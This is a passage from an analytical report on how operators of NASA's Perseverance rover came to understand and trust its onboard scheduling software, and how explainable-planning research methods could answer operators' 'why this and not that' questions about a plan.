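The display and the repeated simulations were both still prototypes in 2022, and the mission was considering a range of other tools. The ground tools that Connell and colleagues presented in 2025 include SSim but no display of many simulated runs.

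The team also dropped a formal campaign of randomized tests while preparing the Onboard Planner for flight. Reich and Chien say that plans and data from about 500 sols on Mars replaced it, although such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. Real sols are probably a better guide to ordinary variation than invented ones. But the plans from those sols all had fixed start times, so the team had to convert them into the new format and simulate them to see how a planner with more freedom would respond.

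### What the rover sends back

Few missions had worked this way. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) warned in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that researchers had not studied the operation of such spacecraft in enough detail for designers of new missions. On Perseverance, the engineers who read the downlink now needed the rover to send a record of the schedule.

The main record is a data product called PlanSummary, which Reich and Chien describe as a snapshot of the entire schedule, including the state of each activity and the initial and final conditions. The rover's data cover what it has done and what it predicts for the rest of the plan.

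SP Dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, down to individual activities, along with diagnostic data and the settings that operators sent to the rover. It can also display SSim's output, so operators can view predicted and real sols in the same tool.

AutoRML copies the plan in COCPIT and changes the copy's times to match the latest data from the rover. Downlink teams can read this copy, called the as-run plan, in the format they already know. Power engineers use it to estimate how much electricity the rover's activities will need, and SSim uses it as a starting point for the next simulation. When data arrive partway through a sol, the later part of the as-run plan is still a prediction.

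None of these records fully shows how the planner made its decisions, and a trace that did would take a lot of data to send. If the planner considered 35 activities in each of 16 runs, it would make 560 placement decisions in a sol. Checking seven types of constraint for each decision would produce nearly 4,000 sets of valid intervals, not counting heating or naps. The actual number would usually be lower because activities leave the list once they have run, but the trace would still leave less room for images in the radio passes.

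JPL's solution was to send the starting conditions to Earth and reconstruct the trace there. A diagnostic tool, test_gen, reruns the rover's scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight. It recovers the scheduling steps and reconstructs the planner's projections of energy, peak power and resource use. This works if the code makes the same choices when run again from the same conditions. Engineers can test that by comparing the new schedule with the one in PlanSummary.

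Engineers can also limit this work to the cases that need it. According to Chien, the Onboard Planner had operated for more than 700 sols by December 2025. At 16 runs per sol, it would have produced more than 11,000 schedules, and nobody would have had reason to question most of them.

### From a changed time to its cause

Suppose the drive in the invented afternoon ends at 14:30, ten minutes early. The scientist who requested the mosaic was expecting it at 14:40.

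The operator first learns what happened from the 15:10 radio pass. The as-run plan now shows the imaging at 14:30 and the mosaic at 15:25. The mosaic's time is a prediction because it hadn't started when the rover sent the data. A later pass confirms it. The operator can now tell the scientist what happened, but not why.

SP Dashboard helps the operator narrow down the cause. The schedule from 14:00 has the mosaic at 14:40, and the next one, from just after the drive, has it at 15:25. The operator can reasonably conclude that the early end of the drive led to the change. But the scientist might well ask why finishing early delayed the mosaic, and the schedules don't show the reason.

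The trace from test_gen shows why the mosaic moved. When the planner reached the imaging in its priority order, it found 40 minutes free before the pass instead of 30. The imaging now fitted, so the planner put it there. That left only five minutes before the pass for the mosaic, and the next opening was at 15:25. The early finish triggered the new schedule, but the mosaic moved because the imaging had priority and now had enough room.

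An operator could use this explanation to improve a similar plan, either by putting the mosaic ahead of the imaging or by making the imaging wait until after the pass. Without the trace, an operator might instead try to estimate the drive's duration more accurately, which could improve the forecast but would leave the mosaic just as sensitive to the next early finish.

Crosscheck wouldn't have explained the delay if it had used the original ground schedule, because the drive ended at 14:40 in that schedule. Its display would have shown a correct reason for a placement that the rover later abandoned.

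Rerunning the scheduler probably wouldn't reproduce a change that Plan Controller made by itself, such as pushing the mosaic to 14:43. To explain a change like that, the operator would have to look at what the rover was doing at 14:40 and infer that the mosaic was waiting for the drive to finish.

Reich and Chien present test_gen as a diagnostic tool from their testing work, and they don't describe any short notes like Crosscheck's that would identify the cause for an operator. Someone who knows the algorithm may have to find the relevant step among hundreds in the trace and explain it to the scientist.

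## What surprised Perseverance's operators, and what fixed it?

An engineer can explain one puzzling sol by reading a trace of the planner's steps. But some of the planner's behaviors puzzled people repeatedly, and JPL needed remedies that didn't require a specialist to read a trace each time. The system's engineers described these surprises in talks in 2024 and 2025, but they didn't say how many operators each one affected and quoted operators and scientists only briefly.

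### Early starts, hidden heating rules and spare energy

The Onboard Planner usually starts an activity as early as its time window allows. An experienced human planner would try to save heat, perhaps by waiting for a warmer hour or scheduling two observations that use the same heater next to each other. Hazelrig and colleagues write that operators who expect a smart choice about heating or time awake might be surprised by how "dumb" the system is.

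JPL accepted this when it designed the planner. Moffi and colleagues explain that the aim was to remove the largest inefficiencies, even if some resources went unused. The flight software can also take a preferred start time for each activity, but Waldram lists this among the features that the mission hasn't switched on and doesn't intend to, because their usefulness didn't justify the work of testing them and preparing operators. A scientist who would like an image at noon therefore has to set its window to open at noon, and the planner may drop the image if the only free time is at 11:30.

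Early starts are useful for drives. The team wants the rover to set off as soon as its motors are warm and keep going until it reaches its battery or time limit. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a prompt start as one reason for the rover's record drive of 411.7 meters on 19 June 2025.

Heating is harder to explain. Gaines calls it by far the most complicated part of the Onboard Planner. Under the old method, operators used cautious temperature forecasts, so preheats often lasted longer than necessary. JPL gave the Onboard Planner forecasts closer to the conditions it expected, and relies on the rover to heat for longer if the hardware is colder than forecast. This saves energy, but a cold morning can delay an activity. At some hours a device is too cold to heat at all. If the rover sleeps during a preheat, the main computer has to hand control of the heaters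 to a separate unit.

The developers had to work around limits in the existing hardware and flight software, which reduced the planner's margins, sometimes to below zero. Users can't see any of this, so according to Hazelrig and colleagues, it can seem as if the rover "doesn't obey the laws of physics". An operator could know an activity's window, duration and dependencies and still be unable to work out why it didn't fit.

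Besides the three unreconciled power models and the optional activities that ran despite a forecast shortage, a full battery caused confusion. The ground model underestimates the battery's charge, so operators can't plan to use all the energy the rover saves, and Waldram explains that the battery sometimes fills up. Because the battery charges while the rover sleeps, the Onboard Planner avoids overcharging it by keeping the main computer on. This drains the battery further than the older method of burning off the excess in resistors. An operator who has learned that the planner saves energy by putting the rover to sleep would then see it stay awake with nothing to do.

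### Teaching operators how the planner behaves

JPL began preparing people well before the Onboard Planner took control in October 2023. From February to May, its developers met the instrument teams every week to work out what would change for them. Between April and September, operators practiced building plans in tabletop exercises. On 25 August, they also began using constraints in real plans while the rover still followed fixed times, so they could get used to the constraints before the planner took control.

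The main course, called Flight School, took place in July 2023. More than 150 staff attended its seven sessions, which included over ten hours of material on planning, uplink, downlink and anomalies. In August, teams rehearsed with the new tools and ran their plans on an Earth-based rover nearly identical to Perseverance. One objective of the rehearsal was for participants to understand what was happening aboard the rover and how to interpret the results. Waldram marks this objective as met but reports no test of anyone's understanding.

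The Onboard Planner chair then gave each shift a specialist who could answer questions. The specialist also produced the as-run plan and checked the new files going to and from the rover. After about six months, other engineers took over these duties. Waldram says that having an expert in the room helped bridge the gap between the training and the new way of working. This is plausible, since a specialist, unlike a course, can answer questions about that day's plan. But nobody has published a count of the questions operators asked, so it is hard to tell whether operators needed less help by the time the post ended.

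Teaching worked best for simple patterns, such as activities usually starting early. Hazelrig and colleagues report that a seminar was enough for a simple concept, but a complex one also required extra automation in the tools. Training alone evidently wasn't enough for the heating rules. Operations leads also needed time to watch the system work for themselves.

Training also helps only while the trained people stay. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the robotic operations team, which plans the rover's driving, arm work and sampling. Maimone and colleagues report that this was 53.2 percent of the team and that, because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40 percent of those who left. They don't say how many had attended Flight School. New staff can watch the recordings, but they missed the rehearsals and the months with a specialist in the room.

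### Restricting what the planner could do

JPL also made the planner easier to predict by giving it less freedom. In its first trial on Mars, the Onboard Planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. A second trial added radio passes, sleep and heating. In the third, it ran real science and engineering activities for a whole sol.

Regular use began with the automatic constraints on order and timing. Fixing the order of five activities leaves an operator one sequence to think about instead of 120, although dependencies and heating would rule out many of those 120. Connell and colleagues considered the extra development work worthwhile because it built trust and gave the team time to test the later features.

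Of JPL's remedies, the restrictions did the most to make the planner itself more predictable, but they also reduced its benefits. Waldram says they made the first version too constrained, so removing them became the top priority for the system once operators trusted it. The second version lifted the restrictions and could also extend drives. The last features the operations side wanted were in use by May 2024, about seven months after the rollout.

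The gradual approach probably reduced how many surprises operators faced at once. But operators came to trust a planner that couldn't reorder their activities, and then had to work with one that could. By then they had good evidence that the software was safe and saved energy, but less experience with the behavior that would be hardest to predict.

Operators didn't always want stricter rules. The ground tools originally combined the time windows of several activities by keeping only the times that fell inside every window, because the developers feared breaking promises to the science and instrument teams and losing their trust. But this felt "draconian" in practice, and the teams accepted a looser rule that Hazelrig and colleagues expected to work 99 percent of the time.

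Instrument teams can still restrict the planner by narrowing the window for a time-critical observation. This makes the start time easier to predict if everything goes well, but it leaves less room for a preheat that takes longer than expected, so the planner is more likely to drop the activity.

### Adding a helper activity

JPL's engineers call an activity brittle when a short delay can make it miss its start window. Suppose an image must start between 11:00 and 11:10, and its camera is expected to need 40 minutes of heating, so the planner starts the preheat at 10:20. If the morning is colder than forecast and the preheat takes 55 minutes, the camera isn't ready until 11:15. The rover then drops the image, even though the plan had enough time and energy for it.

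Operators could protect the image by hand, but they would have to recognize the risk and apply the remedy the same way on every shift. COCPIT, the planning tool, now does this for them. According to Chien, if a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. Hazelrig and colleagues compare the helper to a shock absorber, and its only purpose is to make the rover wake up and start heating sooner.

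In the example, the helper would start at 10:40, so the planner would begin heating the camera at 10:00. Even if heating took 55 minutes, the camera would be warm by 10:55 and imaging could start on time.

The protection uses energy whether or not the morning is cold. The computer stays on longer, the heaters keep the camera warm for an extra 20 minutes, and the preheat may take more energy because it begins at a colder hour. JPL is deliberately using some of the energy that the Onboard Planner saves so that fewer activities are lost.

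This seems a good trade for an observation that would be hard to repeat. Operators don't need to learn how the flight software handles a late preheat or remember a workaround. The rule also stays in the tool when people leave the team.

But a fixed threshold can also cause surprises. Suppose an operator widens an activity's window from 14 minutes to 16 to give it more freedom. Under the rule as Chien states it, the activity would lose its helper. With a 14-minute window and a helper, the preheat could run about 34 minutes over before the activity missed its latest start. With a 16-minute window and no helper, it could run over by only 16 minutes. Relaxing the constraint would therefore make the activity more likely to fail. This follows from the arithmetic of the rule, and none of the engineers report that it has happened.

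### Showing operators the schedule

The displays in SP Dashboard and the simulations in SSim let operators see the planner's tendencies for themselves. This is particularly useful for the early starts, a pattern anyone can see by comparing several schedules with their time windows. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend showing users the system's biases so they can work with them.

The team applied this principle only in part. It chose not to offer operators every type of constraint that the flight software supports. Connell and colleagues say that more capabilities don't always make software better, because operators have to keep them in mind. The choice was probably sensible for operators on a short shift, because a display of every heating rule could leave them unable to find the relevant one.

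For heating, though, the displays left out workarounds that operators sometimes needed to know about. A timeline can show that the preheat started at 10:20 and the image didn't run, but not whether a hidden workaround was the cause. Displays also can't settle a disagreement between power models. If one model predicts that the battery will fall to 45 percent, another predicts 38, and the limit is 40, graphing both predictions doesn't much help the operator decide which to believe.

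JPL hasn't published a comparison of operators working with and without these displays, so how much they reduced surprise is unknown.

### Is it better to explain the behavior or change it?

Hazelrig and colleagues favor automation where they can use it. They found that each change they asked of operators took a corresponding amount of training. Fixing brittle activities by hand was tedious, and teaching the flight software's behavior widely enough for everyone to apply it consistently was, in their word, a "nightmare". They concluded that it was better to automate such concerns away and spare operators the "rabbit hole" of flight software behavior.

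This argument is strong when a problem is common, a simple rule can prevent it, and applying the rule unnecessarily does little harm. Heating delays seem to meet these conditions. Explaining why a cold camera missed its window doesn't recover the lost image, so a plan that avoids the problem is worth more than an explanation afterward.

Operators still need explanations in some cases. Automation can't settle a disagreement about whose observation matters more, and operators have to be able to tell when the automation is wrong or out of date. Hazelrig and colleagues give an example involving SuperCam, an instrument on the rover's mast. A user manually re-enabled a type of SuperCam imaging during radio passes because the automated rule wouldn't catch up for another month or two. The user had to know what the rule was doing to override it.

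Automation can also make the explanation longer. Before the helper, an operator could explain a 10:20 preheat by pointing to the image at 11:00. Now the preheat begins at 10:00 for the helper, which nobody requested and which is there because of a threshold the operator may not know. If the extra heating leaves too little energy for a later observation, the scientist who loses it will need to hear all of this. A note on the helper that identifies which activity it protects, and against what, would preserve the reason without requiring everyone to learn the heating rules in advance.

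The same engineers say that when Simple Planner is going well, it is a magic black box to operators who don't know how it works. When it fails, the causes are less obvious than a simple command error and harder to work around, and experienced operators can feel helpless. Hazelrig and colleagues say that people tolerate this only because the benefits are large, and that an autonomous system needs many successes to make up for a failure.

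A mission can manage if a few specialists understand the difficult cases and everyone else knows the ordinary ones. JPL largely seems to have ended up with this arrangement. Development and testing of the Onboard Planner's flight software had finished by March 2025, but several of the people who did the work were still on the mission. The arrangement is risky if they leave. NASA's *2026 Planetary Mission Senior Review Final Report* (2026) warned that funding the extended mission below the middle of three proposed budgets would significantly increase the risk of mission-ending command and operation errors, citing reduced staffing and the loss of experts who would be important for understanding anomalies. This warning was about the whole mission, not just the planner.

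Chien suggests a way to involve operators without asking them to find every weakness in a plan. Software that modeled how much activity durations vary could warn them when a plan was brittle, for example when an image could run long enough to make the drive miss its latest start. The operator could then set a time at which the rover must stop the image. Unlike a helper that appears automatically, a warning leaves the choice of remedy to the operator. Too many warnings would bring back the workload that JPL was trying to remove, so warnings would work best for the few risks that require a judgment about priorities.

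### What the flight record shows

The Onboard Planner has now worked on Mars for long enough to show that it is dependable. These totals come from talks by Waldram and Chien, with the last row from the abstract of Chien's talk for October 2026:

| Counted up to | Plans | Sols | Activities requested by people | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km |
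| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km |
| December 2025 | over 400 | over 700 | over 12,000 | over 20 km |

Between October 2023 and early 2025, the mission filed 159 reports of incidents, surprises and anomalies. Waldram connects 25 of them to Simple Planner, using a broad definition that includes anything new in operations. Far more of these problems were caught on the ground than on the rover, and six of the reports involved activity failures.

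Waldram attributes 3.5 of those six failures to flaws in the heating data prepared on the ground for the planner, 1.5 to the Onboard Planner's software, and one to a process involving a ground tool. The halves presumably mean that one failure had two causes. Gaines describes a case in which the flight software was one reason an activity wasn't scheduled, but not the only one. In another case, an unusual way of activating a plan exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the whole plan file.

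More than half of the failures came from preparing heating data, a process that was already partly automated, which complicates the case for automation. The ground team had introduced new scripts for this work, but they were imperfect, so people had to review the results by hand and sometimes made mistakes. JPL responded by adding more automated protection against brittle plans, which may well be the right response.

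Six failure reports are still very few for a system that had run 7,810 requested activities, about one report for every 1,300. This isn't the rate at which the planner dropped activities, because operators may not file a report when it leaves one out for an ordinary reason, such as an earlier activity running long. They also may not file one when they expected the wrong start time but the activity ran safely.

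New problems did not clearly become less common over time. Moffi and colleagues counted 19 reports by November 2024, when the mission had used Simple Planner for 204 plans, and six more by early 2025. Both periods had roughly one report per ten plans. The numbers are small, and operators were using more of the planner's features by the second period, so the system may have been improving even though the rate held steady.

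The mission has not gone back to fixed times for normal planning. It has used them during software updates and when Mars passed behind the Sun, and would need them if the rover entered safe mode. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that Simple Planner had been active for every robotic operations activity since sol 934, in October 2023. They write as users of the planner, though one of the twelve authors, Stephen Kuhn, also helped develop and test it.

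This is good evidence that the mission accepted the planner. But the team's criteria for going back mostly concerned time, workload and safety. The team would have reconsidered after a run of single-sol shifts lasting 8 to 8.5 hours, too many workarounds, or almost any odd behavior in the heating. It measured the burden of workarounds by multiplying each one's complexity by how long it would last, then adding the results. The criteria didn't include whether operators could explain or predict the schedule, so the planner could have passed every check even if operators found much of the schedule mysterious.

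Operators also had strong reasons to accept some planner behavior they didn't understand. After two failed attempts to collect samples, on sols 942 and 947, the planner shut the rover down early and saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. This let the team try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging. Hazelrig and colleagues add that some plans would have broken the power limits under any other method. Returning to fixed times would have meant losing these benefits.

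The developers mostly attribute operators' trust to reliability. Parjan and Gaines credit thorough testing, and Reich and Chien say that the small number of anomalies in flight validated that trust. Reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting software to keep a rover safe, but operators can have that trust without being able to predict the planner's decisions.

The rollout can't show how much explanations contributed, because JPL introduced the training, the specialist, the restrictions, the displays and the software fixes together or in quick succession. Everyone on the mission got most of them. To separate their effects, JPL would have needed to compare similar operators working on the same plans with different kinds of help.

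The planner's high success rate is weak evidence that operators understand it. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the work that operators had directly planned. An operator who predicted that every optional activity would run would therefore have been right 96 percent of the time, without knowing anything about heating, priorities or the battery. Knowing how the planner works would matter for identifying the other 4 percent.

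## How can a planner answer "why this and not that?"

Operators usually question an activity's place in a plan because they expected something else. A scientist who asks why an image starts at 15:25 may want to know why it doesn't start at 14:40, and a correct explanation of the 15:25 start might not tell them. Researchers in explainable planning have developed several ways to answer such questions, working mostly on test problems, though some had rovers or satellites in mind.

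Their methods are easiest to compare on a single plan. Suppose a rover can work from 10:00 to 15:00, one activity at a time. Its planner works like Perseverance's, placing activities in priority order as early as it can:

| Order | Activity | Duration | Requirement | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive | 2 h | Starts at 11:00 or later | 11:00 to 13:00 |
| 2 | Cliff mosaic | 1 h | Before the drive | 10:00 to 11:00 |
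| 3 | Rock reading | 1 h | Before the drive | Dropped |

The drive takes the rover away from both the cliff and the rock, so both observations have to happen before it. When the planner gets to the rock reading, the mosaic already fills the hour before the drive. The rover could do all three if it set off at 12:00, but the planner has already placed the drive and can't move it. The scientist who requested the reading wants to know why it isn't in the plan.

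### What people ask about plans

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that a planner should be able to answer. For the rover, they might look like this:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why is the mosaic at 10:00? |
| Why didn't you do something else? | Why isn't the rock reading at 10:00 instead? |
| Why is your choice more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | Why is driving at 11:00 better than driving at noon? |
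| Why can't you do that? | Why is there no plan with a drive at 10:00? |
| Why do you need to replan now? | The mosaic is running late. Why does the drive have to change? |
| Why don't you need to replan? | The mosaic is running late. Why is the plan still good? |

People who ask "why did you do that?" often have an unstated alternative in mind. Fox and colleagues therefore warn against answers that are true but obvious, such as that an action brought the planner closer to its goal. The scientist already knows that the plan includes the mosaic because somebody requested it, and wants to know why the mosaic got the hour that the reading needed.

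To answer questions about replanning, Fox and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the facts that the rest of the plan depends on. In one example, an underwater vehicle detects at time 215 that it can't travel directly between two points. It was due to take that route at time 401, so the system can report the problem early and identify the action that would have failed.

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected questions from 15 people who watched videos of plans from three scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why". Nearly 90 percent compared the plan with some alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan contained an action at all. Only 17 asked why an action was missing, and 24 were about timing or order.

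Mission operators would probably ask a different mix of questions. They know what their colleagues requested, so they can tell what the planner left out, while people watching a video can see only what the robots do. On Perseverance, people also choose most of the activities, so the planner mostly decides when to schedule them and which ones to leave out.

### Replanning with the alternative

A contrastive explanation answers "why A rather than B?" by comparing the plan with one that contains B. The procedure that Krarup and colleagues built has five steps:

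1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the details, such as "Why is the rock reading not in the plan, rather than being in it?"
2. A program turns the question into a constraint, in this case that the plan must include the reading. It does so by adding a new fact, "reading done", to the effects of the reading and making that fact one of the planner's goals.
3. The same planner solves the altered problem.
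4. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid under the original model.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either one.

Users don't need a complete alternative plan. They can keep adding constraints until they accept a plan or give up. The planner stays the same, which is useful if a mission has already tested it.

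Answering each question requires running the planner once more. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 randomly generated questions on 12 planning problems. The median extra wait was under four seconds on every problem, although one question added almost two minutes. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of the problems.

Even a correct comparison may not explain much. In an example by Fox and colleagues with two rovers, a user asks why rover 0 collects a rock sample instead of rover 1. The planner replans without using rover 0 for the sample, and the plan grows from 53 to 63 time units. The original choice is therefore better, but the user may now wonder why rover 1 does everything in the new plan. When the researchers require rover 0 to do something, the planner sends it on a pointless drive. The real reason is in the problem description,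 which shows that rover 0 can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera, so the rock sample is the only useful job it can do.

Krarup and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with warehouse robots. To answer why a robot hadn't prepared a certain shelf, the planner produced a plan in which the robot prepared the shelf but nobody used it. The researchers then required the action to contribute to a goal. In the next plan, the robot put a pallet on the shelf and immediately picked it up again.

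### Why a worse alternative proves little

The invented rover's planner drops whatever doesn't fit, so telling it to include the reading may have no effect. An operator would have to move the reading to the front of the queue. The planner would then schedule the reading at 10:00 and the drive at 11:00, and drop the mosaic. The scientist would hear that including the reading means dropping the mosaic. That is what this planner would do, but the rover could have done both by starting the drive at noon.

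If the alternative is better than the original plan, the original could be improved, because any plan that meets an extra constraint is also valid without it. If the alternative is worse, the comparison shows only that the planner found nothing better. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which the user should be able to verify that the planning method would not have produced the alternative, or that the alternative is no better. The scientist is asking about every plan that includes the reading, so showing one worse plan doesn't meet that standard.

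This problem occurs in practice. In tests by Krarup and colleagues, one question led the planner to a plan about a third shorter than its original. Adding a constraint can't improve on the best possible plan, so the original must have been far from the best. If the user had instead asked a question that produced a longer plan, the original would have looked well justified.

A failure to find any plan is just as hard to interpret. The researchers had already replaced the provably impossible questions, so for the 86 unanswered questions, the alternative might have existed but taken too long to find.

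A solver that can search all the possibilities gives a stronger answer. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes such a system for satellites that photograph Earth. When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out a request, the system forces the request in and solves the problem again. If no schedule can include it, the system removes constraints one at a time to find a minimal nogood, a set of constraints that can't all be met together but could be if any one were dropped. If a schedule can include the request but has a lower total value, the system lists the requests that would have to come out and the value lost. Because the system compares the best schedule with the request against the best one without it, the operator learns the true loss in value under the scheduler's model.

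For the invented rover, this kind of solver would find the plan with the noon drive and report that keeping the reading costs nothing.

In Khan's small test, with three satellites and ten requests, the system took less than half a second to explain why seven of the requests were impossible to schedule. With ten satellites and 200 requests, each explanation took about 11 seconds and the whole set took 14 minutes. An operator asking about only one request could probably wait 11 seconds.

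### What it would cost to keep an activity

A program can also explain a missing activity without proposing a particular plan, by working out which of the team's wishes are incompatible. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of set that show this. A conflict is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan could satisfy the rest if the team gave up any one of them. It is much like a nogood, except that it lists things people want instead of constraints inside the planner. A correction is a smallest set of wishes that the team could give up to make the rest possible.

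Suppose the drive is required, and the rover team adds two preferences. The team would like the drive to finish by 13:30, in time for a radio pass, so that it can choose the next targets that evening. Another scientist would like a 45-minute cloud movie that ends by noon.

To finish by 13:30, the drive must start by 11:30. It will then still be going on at noon, so the movie has to come before it too. That leaves 90 minutes for the mosaic (60), the reading (60) and the movie (45). Any one of them fits, but no two do. There are three conflicts:

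- early finish, mosaic and reading
- early finish, mosaic and movie
- early finish, reading and movie

The team can resolve all of them by giving up the early finish. The rover would make the movie at 10:00, the mosaic at 10:45 and the reading at 11:45, then drive from 12:45 to 14:45. The other three corrections each require giving up two of the observations.

The existing plan includes the early finish and the mosaic. If the team asked how to fit in the reading, the program would report that they have to give up one of those two. This is true whichever planner the team uses, whereas a single alternative plan would depend on the planner. The list also shows that the early finish is part of every conflict, which might lead the team to reconsider how much it needs the pictures that evening.

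The original plan with three activities had no conflict. An operator who learned this would know that the planner's choices had excluded the reading, and that nobody needed to give anything up.

A conflict shows which wishes are incompatible, but not why. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank calculate the smallest change to a resource or time window that would end the conflict. The rover is 30 minutes short of the time it needs to complete the mosaic and the reading and still finish early. The conflict would disappear if the orbiter pass were at 14:00, or if the rover could start work at 9:30. The team can't easily move an orbiter, but it might be able to wake the rover earlier.

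Frank works at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the paper's motivating example is planning for a Mars rover. Eifler and colleagues point out that Crosscheck's developers had identified which constraints blocked an activity, but not how much each one would have to change.

This can take a lot of computation because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of wishes. Fouilhé and colleagues' test problem, about a family's afternoon, had 19 wishes and produced 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They calculated all of these in advance so that users wouldn't have to wait, which meant they had to fix the list of wishes first. On Perseverance, edits during the shift could make earlier calculations out of date.

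Finding the smallest change adds work. The simplest method recalculates the conflicts for every version of a time window, and even a tiny example by Eifler and colleagues with three rock samples has 25 versions. Their faster algorithms reuse earlier results, because any combination that is possible under strict limits stays possible when the limits loosen. But their model uses whole units of time and allows only one action at a time, whereas on Perseverance heating runs alongside other activities.

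### Correcting the scientist's model

Sometimes a plan seems wrong to a person because they have different information from the planner. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that explaining a plan only in terms of the planner's model is inadequate in most realistic situations. Its method, model reconciliation, suggests changes to the person's model until the plan is the best one in that model too.

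Leave the movie aside and suppose that the team now requires the drive to finish by 13:30. The planner's plan is then the best available in its own model, because there isn't time for both observations and the mosaic has priority. The scientist disagrees, and sees the problem differently in three ways:

| | Planner's model | Scientist's model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of rock reading | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
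| More important observation | Mosaic | Rock reading |
| End of working day | 15:00 | 16:00 |

In the scientist's model, the rover has time for the mosaic at 10:00, the reading at 11:00 and the drive at 11:30, so a plan without the reading looks like a mistake to them.

The program searches for the smallest set of corrections to the scientist's beliefs that makes the planner's plan come out best. If it corrects only the length of the reading, the scientist will see that there is room for just one observation, but will still prefer the reading. If it corrects only the priorities, the scientist will still think both observations fit. It therefore has to correct the length and the priorities. It doesn't have to correct the scientist's mistake about when the working day ends, because the drive has to start by 11:30 in either case. The explanation would be that the reading takes an hour and that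 the mosaic has priority.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes finding an explanation as a search through the information the planner could give. If the operator's understanding differs from the planner's model in three places, there are eight possible sets of corrections, counting the empty one. With 20 differences there are more than a million, and checking each set requires working out which plan would be best after those corrections.

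The method is attractive because it gives the scientist only the facts that matter to the disagreement, but the program has to know what the scientist believes. COCPIT records the constraints people enter, and a time window of 10:00 to 11:30 doesn't show that someone thinks the reading takes half an hour. Dozens of people with different specialties and experience work on a Perseverance plan, so a single assumed model of their beliefs would be wrong for many of them.

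Even a known model can be hard to use. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up study with the same main title, points out that a program would also have to account for a person's cognitive abilities and preferences that are difficult to state.

A detailed question can give the program some of the information it needs. If the scientist proposes the reading at 11:00 and the drive at 11:30, a program could compare those times with its own model and detect the missing half hour without knowing anything else the scientist believed. Krarup and colleagues similarly don't assume that the planner has the person's model. Their method requires only that the planner and the person use the same names for actions and objects.

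The table also treats the scientist's view of the reading's importance as an error. Unlike the reading's length, which is a fact about the rover, its importance is a matter of opinion that the team may need to discuss. The scientist's model can also be the better one. Reconciling it with MAPGEN's original model would have wrongly taught the scientist that 10:05 was as good as noon for a spectrometer reading. On Perseverance, even the engineers had three power models that disagreed. A mission would need a way to correct the planner's model as well as the scientist's.

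### Arguments for and against

Argumentation represents a decision as a set of arguments that support or attack each other, and it can be as strict as the methods above. In *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018) built argument structures for a standard scheduling problem so that every consistent set of arguments of a certain kind corresponds to exactly one valid schedule. Their explanations can therefore prove that a schedule is valid or show why it isn't.

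*Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) uses a looser version for a satellite that takes images of Earth, analyzes them and sends them down. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, made the schedule. To explain a choice, the researchers give each condition a positive weight if it supports the action and a negative weight if it counts against it. They then compare the sum of the weights with the sums for the other possible actions.

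In one of their examples, the satellite sends down an image of target 4 instead of target 7:

| | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Mission goal | 1 | 1 |
| Analyzed image in memory | 1 | 1 |
| Ground station available | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduler's own probability | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| Competing actions | −0.689 | −1.633 |
| Total | 4.013 | 2.125 |

Powell and Riccardi conclude that the scheduler made a justifiable decision. But the table's four rows about the satellite's circumstances are identical for the two targets. All of the difference comes from the probability that the scheduler gave each action, which the method also uses to calculate the effect of competing actions. The table therefore shows only that the scheduler chose target 4 because it rated target 4 higher, and an operator would still want to know why the rating was higher.

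The researchers also set many of the weights by hand. Their rules give −5 to an image whose target isn't visible, so that other conditions can't outweigh this. But a worked example uses −1, and an impossible image ends up with a positive total of about 1.5.

This version of argumentation considers only what the satellite could do at a given moment. For the invented rover at 10:00, it would compare the mosaic with the reading and find that the mosaic had priority. It would not account for the later drive, which left room for only one of them. The method also required more than 3,500 calculations for each of the 9,000 moments in the satellite's schedule.

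Khan tested what can go wrong when developers build explanations separately from the scheduler. The comparison program looked at the finished schedule and reported whatever was blocking the most promising opportunity to take each image. For two of the seven impossible requests, it cited both a missing radio link and full storage, although full storage alone was enough to block them. An operator relying on that explanation might have booked an extra ground station unnecessarily.

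Three other requests were blocked on one kind of satellite by the missing link and on another by full storage. The comparison program reported only the link. Khan considers this omission the more serious failure and warns that incomplete explanations lead to repairs that don't work. By Khan's own account, though, removing either obstacle would have been enough in these three cases. An operator who added a radio link would have succeeded without knowing that freeing some storage might be easier.

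Khan designed both the test case and the comparison program, and acknowledges that a more thorough program would make fewer mistakes. The test is better evidence that such errors can happen than of how common they are.

### Putting the answer into words

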